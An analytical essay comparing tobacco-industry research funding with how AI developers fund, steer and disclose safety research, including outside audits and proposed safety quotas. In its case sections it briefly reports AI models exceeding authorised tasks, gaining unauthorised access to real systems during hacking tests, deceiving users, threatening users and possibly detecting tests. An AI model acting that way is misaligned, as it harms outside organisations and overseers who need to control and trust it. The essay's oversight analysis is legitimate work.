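The bodies that repeated the Council's problems gave companies a say over the agenda, either openly or through a second way of awarding money that bypassed the outside experts. With the second way, the experts' reputation could make projects they had never approved look respectable. Industry money cannot fully explain these problems, because car and engine makers paid for about half of the core work of the Health Effects Institute, which did not repeat them. The quality of the scientists cannot fully explain them either, since the Council had excellent ones.

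The Tobacco Working Group and the caries programme are the best evidence that who sets the agenda matters more than who pays. The government paid for both, and companies had no power to cut the budgets, but they still influenced what officials studied through their places in the group, the information they withheld and the drafts they supplied. A public agency that relies on companies for knowledge of their products will find this influence hard to avoid, and a regulator of AI developers would be in much the same position.

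The comparison is weak because it covers only a handful of programmes, which people know about because they turned out well or badly. A fair test would classify research bodies by their rules before anyone looked at their results. The evidence is also uneven, because lawsuits made millions of the tobacco companies' private documents public, but nobody has published a similar collection from engine makers. The Health Effects Institute might look less impressive if someone did.

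The industries' interests also differed. An engine maker can respond to evidence of harm by selling a cleaner engine, but the cigarette companies never found a cigarette safe enough to do the same. Engine makers also had less to gain from delaying research, because their regulator could act without waiting for the Institute's results, as it did in 1997. The Institute's rules may have worked partly because its sponsors could accept unfavorable results.

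The table compares the programmes at each point of control. The entries for university research are based on the usual rule that scientists keep their data and may publish their results.

| Programme | Who pays | Who sets the agenda | Who picks the scientists | Who owns the data | Who decides on publication | Who can cut next year's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council, grants-in-aid | Cigarette companies | Applicants, within the Council's limits | Scientific Director, usually following the Board's scores | Grantees | Grantees | Cigarette companies |
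| Council, special projects | Cigarette companies | Companies' lawyers | Lawyers, with the Scientific Director's approval | Recipients | Recipients, sometimes with lawyers' advice | Cigarette companies |
| Health Effects Institute | Environmental Protection Agency and engine makers | Institute, after consulting sponsors | Research Committee | Investigators, who must share it | Institute, which publishes all results | Each sponsor, for its own share |
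| California's tobacco programme | Smokers, through a cigarette tax | University of California, within the law | University, using outside reviewers' scores | Grantees | Grantees | State legislature, within limits; falling sales also reduce it |
| Center for Indoor Air Research, peer-reviewed | Tobacco companies | Center | Center, with its Science Advisory Board | Grantees | Grantees | Tobacco companies |
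| Center for Indoor Air Research, special-reviewed | Tobacco companies | Tobacco executives | Tobacco executives | Recipients | Recipients, sometimes under company influence | Tobacco companies |
| Philip Morris External Research Program | Philip Morris | Philip Morris | Outside reviewers and an anonymous company committee | Grantees | Grantees | Philip Morris |
| Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, to 2023 | Philip Morris International | Foundation, within its agreed purpose | Foundation | Grantees | Grantees; Foundation for its own reports | Philip Morris International |
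| Tobacco Working Group | US government | National Cancer Institute, with company scientists | National Cancer Institute | Government and contractors; companies kept their own | National Cancer Institute | US government |
| National Caries Program | US government | Dental institute, partly using the sugar industry's text | Dental institute | Government and contractors | Government and contractors | US government |

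## How far AI safety research resembles the tobacco case

An AI developer pays its safety researchers, chooses their questions, owns their data and decides whether they may publish. Philip Morris had the same powers over the laboratory where Victor DeNoble studied nicotine, and it used them to withdraw a paper that a journal had accepted. Another company could use them honestly, so how far the resemblance goes depends on what AI developers have done with them.

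### Who pays and who decides

Developers do not publish full accounts of their spending on safety research, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the field the companies fund. Much of the work happens inside the companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI employ teams that work on alignment, test new models for dangerous abilities and try to explain how models produce their answers internally. These teams can study a model before its release, with computing power that few universities could buy.

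The developers also pay outside researchers. Anthropic runs a fellowship in which its staff mentor researchers on safety projects for several months. In December 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Recipients can generally publish, but the company picks the people and the broad subject, so industrial selection could occur without anyone interfering in a study.

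The AI Safety Fund looks most like the Council, because competing companies pay into it together. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced the Fund that October with a little over $10 million from the four companies and several philanthropists. The Council was spending more than that every year by the early 1990s. A separate non-profit, the Meridian Institute, ran the Fund at first, with advice from a committee of outside experts and company staff. In 2025 the Forum, whose members are the developers, took over the administration.

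The British government set up what is now the UK AI Security Institute in 2023, with initial funding of £100 million, to test and study the leading developers' models. Since 2025 the Institute has also led the Alignment Project, a grant programme that began with about £15 million from governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department. These institutes choose what they study, but they have generally needed a developer's cooperation to examine a model before its release. Charitable foundations pay for much of the remaining work.

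### What the companies' research covers

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, a working paper for the Social Science Research Council, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared the published work of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that of six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and used an AI model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided the credit among the institutions.

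By that measure, 16 per cent of the companies' papers dealt with safety and reliability, compared with 12 per cent of the universities'. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also each received more citations for such work than any of the six universities.

The companies wrote mostly about alignment and about testing models before release. Research on bias, meaning systematic errors that depend on things like a person's race, sex or income, came mainly from universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risks that arise once people are using a system:

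| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Behavioural risks, such as flattery and persuasion | 16 | 6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |
| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 |

Together with two smaller subjects, these made up about 4 per cent of the companies' papers and 6 per cent of the universities'. The gap is small, so company control cannot explain most of the neglect. Universities may have neglected these subjects partly because they lack data, since the companies keep the records of how people use their products. A keyword search also misses papers that use other words. The study is better evidence that both groups neglected these subjects than that the companies avoided them.

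Even so, the missing subjects are awkward for the companies. None of the behavioural papers dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots, although families had already sued the chatbot company Character.AI, alleging that its products had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. A company that studied these subjects closely might produce evidence that could be used against it in a lawsuit.

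The comparison with the Council still mostly favours AI developers. The Council's own president estimated that no more than a tenth of its grants had anything to do with smoking, whereas alignment research is about the models that the companies sell. If AI developers are practising agenda control, they do it by choosing which dangers of their product to study.

### The argument that the industries are alike

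The best-known comparison is Abdalla and Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), whose title alludes to Project Whitecoat, the tobacco industry's effort to recruit scientists on secondhand smoke. Abdalla and Abdalla checked whether 267 computer science professors at Berkeley, MIT, Stanford and Toronto had taken money from 14 large technology companies, including OpenAI. They could establish the funding of 149, of whom 77 (52 per cent) had received a grant or award from one of the companies. The share rose to 84 per cent when they also counted graduate funding and past jobs. Of the 33 professors with known histories who had written about the ethics of AI, 32 had some tie to the companies.

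These figures cover four elite departments in 2020. The broader count includes people who had done a single internship years earlier, and professors who list no funding on their websites may differ from those who do. The figures do not show what effect the money had. Abdalla and Abdalla state that they cannot prove that the companies meant to influence academics, because no lawsuit has opened the companies' files. They also admit to choosing tobacco partly to "leverage the negative gut reaction" that readers have to it. They write that lawyers usually decided what the Council funded, which was true of the special projects but not of the grants.

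Abdalla and Abdalla make a claim about incentives, which needs different evidence from a claim about intent. Historians can say what the cigarette companies intended because they have the letters in which executives and publicists explained it. For AI developers there are leaks, court filings and resignation letters, but no comparable archive. Critics can show that a company benefits when researchers don't ask certain questions, and that it has the power to keep those questions from being asked. They cannot yet show that anyone planned this, which is a reason to distrust any account that infers AI companies' intent from the tobacco documents.

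The incentive is stronger in one respect than it was in tobacco. Doll and Hill could interview patients and count deaths without help from the cigarette companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that technology companies routinely collect data on their users, so they are likely to notice harm before anyone else. The companies' scientists usually sign confidentiality agreements and need permission to publish. Outsiders can test a released AI model by asking it questions, but they cannot see how millions of other people use it or what the company found before release.

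*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares recent calls to wait for better evidence before regulating AI with the tobacco industry's calls for more research. It criticizes a 2024 article in which 17 researchers argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. The article did not disclose that five of the 17, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had ties to companies that regulation might affect. The researchers later added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, without saying what these were.

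The failure to disclose is a real fault, but it does not make the argument wrong, and many who make it have no company to protect. When the cigarette companies asked for more research in 1954, doctors had already compared thousands of smokers with non-smokers. By contrast, the worst harms that people fear from AI have not happened, so a person could honestly doubt them. Casper and colleagues argue more convincingly that time alone will not produce the evidence, because AI companies hold much of it and choose what to release. Waiting for more evidence is therefore reasonable only if people outside the companies can examine what they hold.

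*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 ways in which companies can bend regulation in their favour, from lobbying to sponsoring research. Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances of these in 100 news articles. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and ways of getting round existing law.

Birhane and colleagues say that their catalogue cannot show what effect the tactics had. They collected a quarter of the articles themselves because these concerned such tactics. The other 75 came from Reuters coverage of AI regulation, and they found at least one tactic in 64 of them. The two people who labelled each article agreed completely on only 21 articles before discussing their answers, and had no label in common on 35, which suggests that the categories leave a lot to judgement. The count is also mainly about regulation, so it is weak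 evidence about whether companies distort safety research.

Some specialists worry about industry influence on AI research. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), 10 of the 17 policy experts interviewed said the industry affects American policy by influencing academics, and 15 said it does so by influencing the agenda. Some of the experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted the rigour and neutrality of research from AI companies. One of them also suspected the AI safety community of prejudice against traditional universities. Interviews like these are useful evidence of what specialists suspect, but they can't replace a count of results like the one Barnes and Bero made for secondhand smoke, and nobody seems to have made one for AI safety.

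### Cases of work held back

The most serious allegation concerns children. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe documents about Meta's virtual reality headsets that four employees gave to the US Congress. Meta staff had worried since at least 2017 that children were lying about their ages to use products meant for older people. The four employees alleged that the company deleted and edited evidence of harm, and that its lawyers advised researchers not to gather sensitive data about children. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

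That reply is partly convincing, since American law limits the data companies may collect from children. But the alleged advice resembles J.K. Wells's advice to Brown & Williamson, because it would prevent the evidence from being collected at all. The headsets are not AI models, though Meta also develops AI models.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish, with a six-month delay for papers on generative AI that it considered strategic. One person told the newspaper that the company had blocked research showing its Gemini model to be less capable or less safe than rivals. The company had also reportedly stopped a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it might look like retaliation. Someone close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws. Strauss and colleagues found that DeepMind's published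 output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. This fits the report, but a wish to keep profitable ideas from competitors would explain most of the decline, even if the company had no intention of hiding danger.

*Wired* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left that September, told colleagues in a parting message that the economic research team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. OpenAI said it had widened the scope of its economic research. The team studied jobs rather than safety, but critics made a similar complaint about the Council, that the companies paying for its research wanted it to be reassuring.

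OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI launched in November 2024 to measure AI models. Epoch disclosed the payment only in December, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the payment, and OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, admitted that the group should have been more open. He said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. FrontierMath measures ability, not safety, and nobody has shown that the score was false. But readers who assumed that Epoch was independent of OpenAI lacked a fact they needed, as did readers of special-project articles that did not mention the Council.

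Sometimes a company does not explain what went wrong. In February 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot for its Bing search engine that sometimes became hostile and threatened users. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of what had caused it.

Most of what is known about the Google and OpenAI cases comes from unnamed or departing employees. None of the five cases shows a developer concealing evidence that a model could cause a catastrophe, but they do show that people with commercial or legal responsibilities can influence what researchers collect and publish. A company that wanted to hide a safety finding could therefore use existing procedures.

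### Developers that advertise the danger

The obvious objection to the tobacco comparison is that cigarette companies denied the danger of their product, while AI developers often talk about it. In May 2023 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, whereas no cigarette company president gave a similar warning in 1954.

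Developers also publish alarming findings about their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may have more hidden abilities, and may notice tests more often, than the company believes. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it also admitted that safeguards against helping people build biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses other admissions, including an instance in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring.

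Anthropic's disclosure differs substantially from the tobacco case, in which Alan Rodgman's data on cancer-causing compounds in smoke stayed in R.J. Reynolds's files. But Anthropic decided what to include, and readers can give it full credit only if it left out nothing worse. Developers are also not always the first to disclose problems. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a hacking test. Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in October.

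OpenAI has gone further than disclosure. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised. Releasing it would have brought in money, so this is good evidence that safety tests can change what a developer does.

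OpenAI's decision to hold back the model is weaker evidence of what a developer would do if safety and profit conflicted. Customers do not want a model that deceives them or does things they never asked for, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back. The company set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A cigarette maker might also have held back a brand it found unusually harsh and later sold a replacement.

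Perhaps the most important difference between the industries is that AI developers, like engine makers but unlike cigarette companies, can sell the results of much of their safety research. Strauss and colleagues note that alignment work helped make Anthropic's and OpenAI's products successful because it taught models to follow instructions. A developer therefore has a commercial interest in learning why its models misbehave.

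That interest covers only the problems a developer can fix at a tolerable price. It gives the developer little reason to study harms to people who are not its customers, or to look for evidence that a whole line of models is too dangerous to build. On those questions, its position is closer to that of the cigarette companies.

Many people at AI companies are frightened of what they are making. Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some thought training should stop. Some have resigned and publicly explained why, which scientists at cigarette companies rarely did while it could still have made a difference.

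AI companies that depend on scarce researchers have to listen to them, so fear of AI among the staff gives the public some protection. The Council's history suggests that this may not be enough, because the tobacco companies kept reassuring smokers whatever their own scientists and the Council's grantees believed. Researchers' concerns protect the public only when the researchers can publish them or stop the company from doing what worries them.

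Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that talk of catastrophe is itself the industry's way of avoiding regulation. Cigarette companies asked for more evidence of present harm, whereas AI executives, on this account, point to a terrible future, which makes discrimination, deepfakes and false information look minor and suggests that only the companies can control their creations. Kayser-Bril notes that Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in developing new language models in March 2023, and that none of them paused. He also notes that the president of the European Commission took up the language of extinction that September, praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed, and later pushed to weaken the EU's AI law.

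This is partly right, because developers do write much more about some dangers than others, as Strauss and colleagues found. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) found that talk of safety and risk dominated OpenAI's public documents, without the concepts that academic and campaigning ethicists use. If politicians have limited attention, this emphasis could draw it away from present harms even if every executive is sincere.

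The claim about intent is much weaker. Kayser-Bril offers no document that shows a plan, and thinks executives more likely saw that the story worked than agreed on it in secret. The fear also predates today's chatbots, since Strauss and colleagues trace it to writings by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2002 and Nick Bostrom in 2014. Talk of catastrophe has not reliably kept regulation away, either. In 2024 it inspired a California bill, SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed. Members of Congress who also opposed the bill complained, in a letter that Casper and colleagues quote, that there was little scientific evidence of such dangers. The tobacco industry had also demanded more evidence, but here the demand was used against regulating the risk that was supposed to be the distraction.

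AI safety research only loosely resembles distraction research. The tobacco industry's research on asbestos drew attention to another industry's product, whereas a developer that warns its own models could cause a catastrophe is accepting blame for a worse danger than the ordinary ones. The more likely problem is that the developer takes public credit for studying catastrophe while neglecting those ordinary dangers.

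### What outsiders could check at Anthropic

Outside review is the best test of a developer's account of itself. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's August report in stages. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, examined the claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but did neither. METR made small wording changes after Anthropic commented.

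Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The published report alone would have given readers too favourable a view, even though it included much that was unflattering to Anthropic.

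METR then gained closer access to Anthropic. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reported that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff company computers, desks and almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up any veto over their published risk analysis but kept the right to remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

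That is a respectable reason, and many people worried about an AI race would agree with it. The terms also let METR disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and say whether a conclusion depended on the redacted material, which none of the Council's critics could have done. But readers still have to trust METR, because they cannot weigh the missing evidence.

Anthropic said in its public report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Both descriptions are accurate, but by leaving out the estimate, the public one gives the impression that the company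 was comfortably below a line it may already have crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the danger from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had passed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's independence is disputed. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it examines, and has only authority that Anthropic could withdraw. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre where some of those employees also have desks. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

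METR's published record partly addresses this concern. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered an earlier Anthropic report, said that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. A captive reviewer would have been unlikely to write that. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, since Anthropic invited METR in and could ask it to leave. The Council's Scientific Advisory Board was also made up of respected outsiders, and it too served as long as the companies chose to pay for it.

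Outside access has helped uncover at least one incident that an AI company had missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. In August, while gathering files for METR to read, its staff came across transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that one of these contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

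## How a mandated AI safety share could be steered, and what would prevent it

Anthropic let METR in by choice, and AI developers also choose how much safety research to do. Several proposals would set a minimum. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) is the best known, and its 25 authors include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. It called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The researchers estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications dealt with safety. Some of the researchers work in the field that would receive the money, so they had an interest in a large figure, though that doesn't make it too large.

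OpenAI had made a similar promise in July 2023, when it pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. The amount was fixed and would not grow with the company's computing power. If a company's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of its first-year stock would be only 2.5 per cent of its fourth-year stock. OpenAI dissolved the team doing this work in May 2024, after both its leaders had left. *Fortune* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to providing the promised amount.

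In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, published a recommendation called Plan A. In the group's *AI 2040*, the US and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan includes minimum shares of computing power for customers and for "transparent safety research", as the economist Li Gan explains in a study of who should pay for such a rule.

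*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a developer that uses 50 per cent of its computing power to make models more capable, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent to serve customers. If a third of its research computing went to safety, that would be about 18 per cent of its total, more than triple the current amount. In one of Gan's scenarios, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. These probabilities are based on Gan's judgements about risk and are not offered as forecasts. The calculation also assumes that computing power spent on safety produces knowledge that makes AI less dangerous. A developer that controlled its own research could meet the quota without producing much of that knowledge.

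No government is known to have a mandated safety share in force. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. Neither law requires a minimum amount of safety research.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. They agreed to four layers of checks (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A developer should have controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor that assesses them, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.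 The companies are to hire the auditors by 31 December and have January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described it as only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

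The accord covers controls and sets no minimum for research. An outside auditor could be an improvement on the Council, where nobody was responsible for checking what the companies told the public. But the company hires the auditor, and an auditor who checks that a monitoring system works does not have to ask which dangers the developer has chosen not to study. A mandated share would require developers to do research, but they could still steer it at every stage, from the definition of safety to the press release.

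### What counts as safety research

The Council counted basic work on growth factors as research into smoking and health. An AI developer could similarly stretch its definition of safety research to include work it would have done anyway. Teaching a model to follow instructions is alignment research, and it also makes the model easier to sell. Bengio and colleagues reasonably list robustness, meaning that a model behaves predictably in unfamiliar situations, as a safety research subject. But a team fixing a coding assistant that fails on unusual programs could also call its work robustness research.

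Test scores would not settle such disputes. Casper and colleagues cite a systematic study which found that many tests meant to measure whether models are harmless mainly measured general ability. A developer could therefore improve its safety scores by building a more capable model, then try to count part of the cost toward the safety quota.

The accounts might not help much either. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. An inspector can count chips, and a cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but neither can easily tell why a developer ran a particular experiment. Some experiments also serve both safety and capabilities research.

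Companies have relabelled spending to meet a research threshold before. China gave a lower tax rate to companies whose research spending passed a set percentage of their sales. The economists Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu, Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Daniel Yi Xu estimated in 2021 that relabelled expenses made up about a quarter of the research that companies reported. The policy also increased real research, so a threshold can be useful, but an AI regulator should expect some relabelling.

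The AI Futures Project's word "transparent" suggests one remedy. If developers had to publish a list of what they counted toward the quota, outsiders could object to any product improvements on it. A regulator could also reserve part of the quota for subjects that developers have little commercial reason to study, so that disputes about the rest would matter less.

### Who chooses the questions

The Council would not fund comparisons of the health effects of different cigarette brands. The most likely equivalent in AI is funding research on how people use a product instead of how the company designed it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think social media companies have already done this. Facebook's researchers published a study arguing that users contributed more to political polarisation than the company's algorithm did. Google, Facebook and Twitter all paid for or assisted research on labels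 that discourage users from sharing false posts. An AI developer could similarly study why lonely people become attached to chatbots without studying whether its training rewards chatbots for keeping people talking.

Nobody has shown that AI developers choose their questions for this reason. Whatever their motives, an outside body could set some of the questions, much as the Health Effects Institute does for engine makers. Such a body could commission studies on whether a model behaves well only when it detects a test, a problem that Bengio and colleagues single out. The National Institutes of Health official who met the tobacco companies in 1968 had found that commissioning studies worked better than waiting for applications when he needed a specific answer.

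An outside body would still depend on developers to tell it what their newest models can do, as the government's Tobacco Working Group depended on cigarette companies. It should therefore be able to question the developers' research staff without managers present.

### Who does the research

The cigarette companies chose Clarence Cook Little and then had no need to direct him. For its study of the 2020 US election, Meta chose two academics with existing ties to the company to lead the outside team. They could pick their own colleagues, but only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta programme, and Meta had to approve every experiment. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that the independent observer Meta had invited to watch the project called this "independence by permission".

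A developer also decides which of its own researchers to keep. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google had asked her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Either way, her colleagues learned that a dispute over a paper could end with a researcher leaving the company.

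For outside research, developers could pay into a fund and let someone else choose the scientists. Choosing at random among qualified applicants would make it even harder for companies to favor scientists whose work suits them. But some work on unreleased models requires a developer's own staff. Their independence depends on employment terms, such as a rule requiring the developer to explain to the regulator why it dismissed someone whose work counted towards the quota.

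### Access to models and data

When the Council helped pay for the Framingham Heart Study, it wanted to control the data. An AI developer controls its own data from the start, and outside researchers need its help to see real conversations or unreleased models.

Social media research shows how such help can go wrong even if the company means well. Meta set up a programme called Social Science One to share data with academics, who waited almost two years for it. After publishing several papers, they learned that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences Meta had identified. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that the error was deliberate, but the academics had no other data to check Meta's against.

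Restrictions can also prevent researchers from asking the most important question. Under a more recent arrangement between Meta and the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes transparent research, four laboratories will receive data about teenage users but may not ask what those teenagers saw. Meta's researchers had found that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5 per cent of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3 per cent for other teenagers. The four laboratories could not check that finding or make a similar one.

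Bengio and colleagues would require developers to give outside auditors on-site access from the start of a model's development. The auditors could examine the model's internal workings and train it further, to see whether it could acquire dangerous abilities that ordinary questions had not revealed. A regulator could extend the same right to researchers whose studies count towards the quota. The regulator would also need a way to compare the data those researchers receive with the company's original records.

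### Lawyers and confidentiality

Brown & Williamson's lawyer advised the company to stop producing awkward research abroad. A company can achieve something similar without stopping the research by having its lawyers commission it and then claiming legal privilege. Companies have tried this after data breaches. The American bank Capital One hired the security firm Mandiant through its lawyers after a breach in 2019, and customers who sued had to persuade a court to make the bank hand over Mandiant's report. A developer could do the same with tests of its models. The remedy is a simple rule that a study does not count towards the quota if the developer claims privilege over the results.

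Internal warnings can also stay secret without any legal device. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report from September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The staff apparently did their job, but the public learned of the warnings from a newspaper.

Bengio and colleagues recommend legal protection for whistleblowers and mandatory incident reporting, and SB 53 already requires some of both from developers in California. These rules help most when an employee can point to a specific danger or a broken law, and much less when lawyers ask a scientist to change a paper's wording, because few people would risk their careers to report that.

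### Which results come out

Philip Morris decided which findings from its German laboratory to release, including one that linked green tea to lung cancer. Meta's researchers have published findings that Facebook helps people to grieve, live longer and vote. These findings may all be correct. But Meta kept private its research on how Instagram affected teenagers' mental health until an employee, Frances Haugen, leaked it in 2021.

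The standard remedy is advance registration. Researchers publicly post their question and method before they begin, so others can see whether a result is missing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say this may not be enough, because a company can run an experiment privately and register it only after seeing an encouraging result. It can also change the conditions afterwards. Meta and its academic partners registered the 2020 election studies in advance, and one of these listed three dozen departures from its plan. But Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful posts during the study period and had not told the journal's reviewers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution.

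A mandated share would make registration easier to enforce, because the developer would want its studies to count towards the share. The regulator could refuse to count any study that the developer had not registered before using computing power on it, and could check the register against the computer logs. It would also have to punish developers that reported results late. American law has required companies and universities to report the results of many clinical trials since 2007. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre of the University of Oxford checked 4,209 of these trials in 2019 and found that only 41 per cent had reported on time and 64 per cent had reported at all.

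### Advertising the amount

R.J. Reynolds told a school principal about its research spending long after the Surgeon General had reported that smoking causes lung cancer. An AI developer could advertise a mandated share even more effectively, because it could truthfully say it met a government standard for safety research.

Technology companies have sought this kind of credit before. Bak-Coleman and colleagues quote researchers who thought Facebook had set up Social Science One to win good publicity and ease political pressure. That is the opinion of disappointed academics, but it matches the reasons Hill and Knowlton gave the cigarette companies for using the word "research".

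A regulator could require that any public statement about safety spending come with a list of the questions studied and the answers so far. Someone outside the company should write the annual summary, since at the Council a salaried director wrote it. American developers would probably challenge a rule about their advertising on free speech grounds, and such disputes can last for years, as the one over Judge Kessler's corrective statements did.

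### Work done by AI agents

The Council had to find more scientists when it wanted more studies, but an AI developer can increasingly use AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. If the quota is a share of computing power, a developer could meet it by running thousands of small automated experiments.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI in October 2026, tests whether such agents can invent something. Epoch gave two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours each on specialised AI chips to devise a new way to train a model. It compared their results with those of a recent method invented by people, which neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain after Epoch allowed for its slowness and excluded the effect of lucky reruns. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

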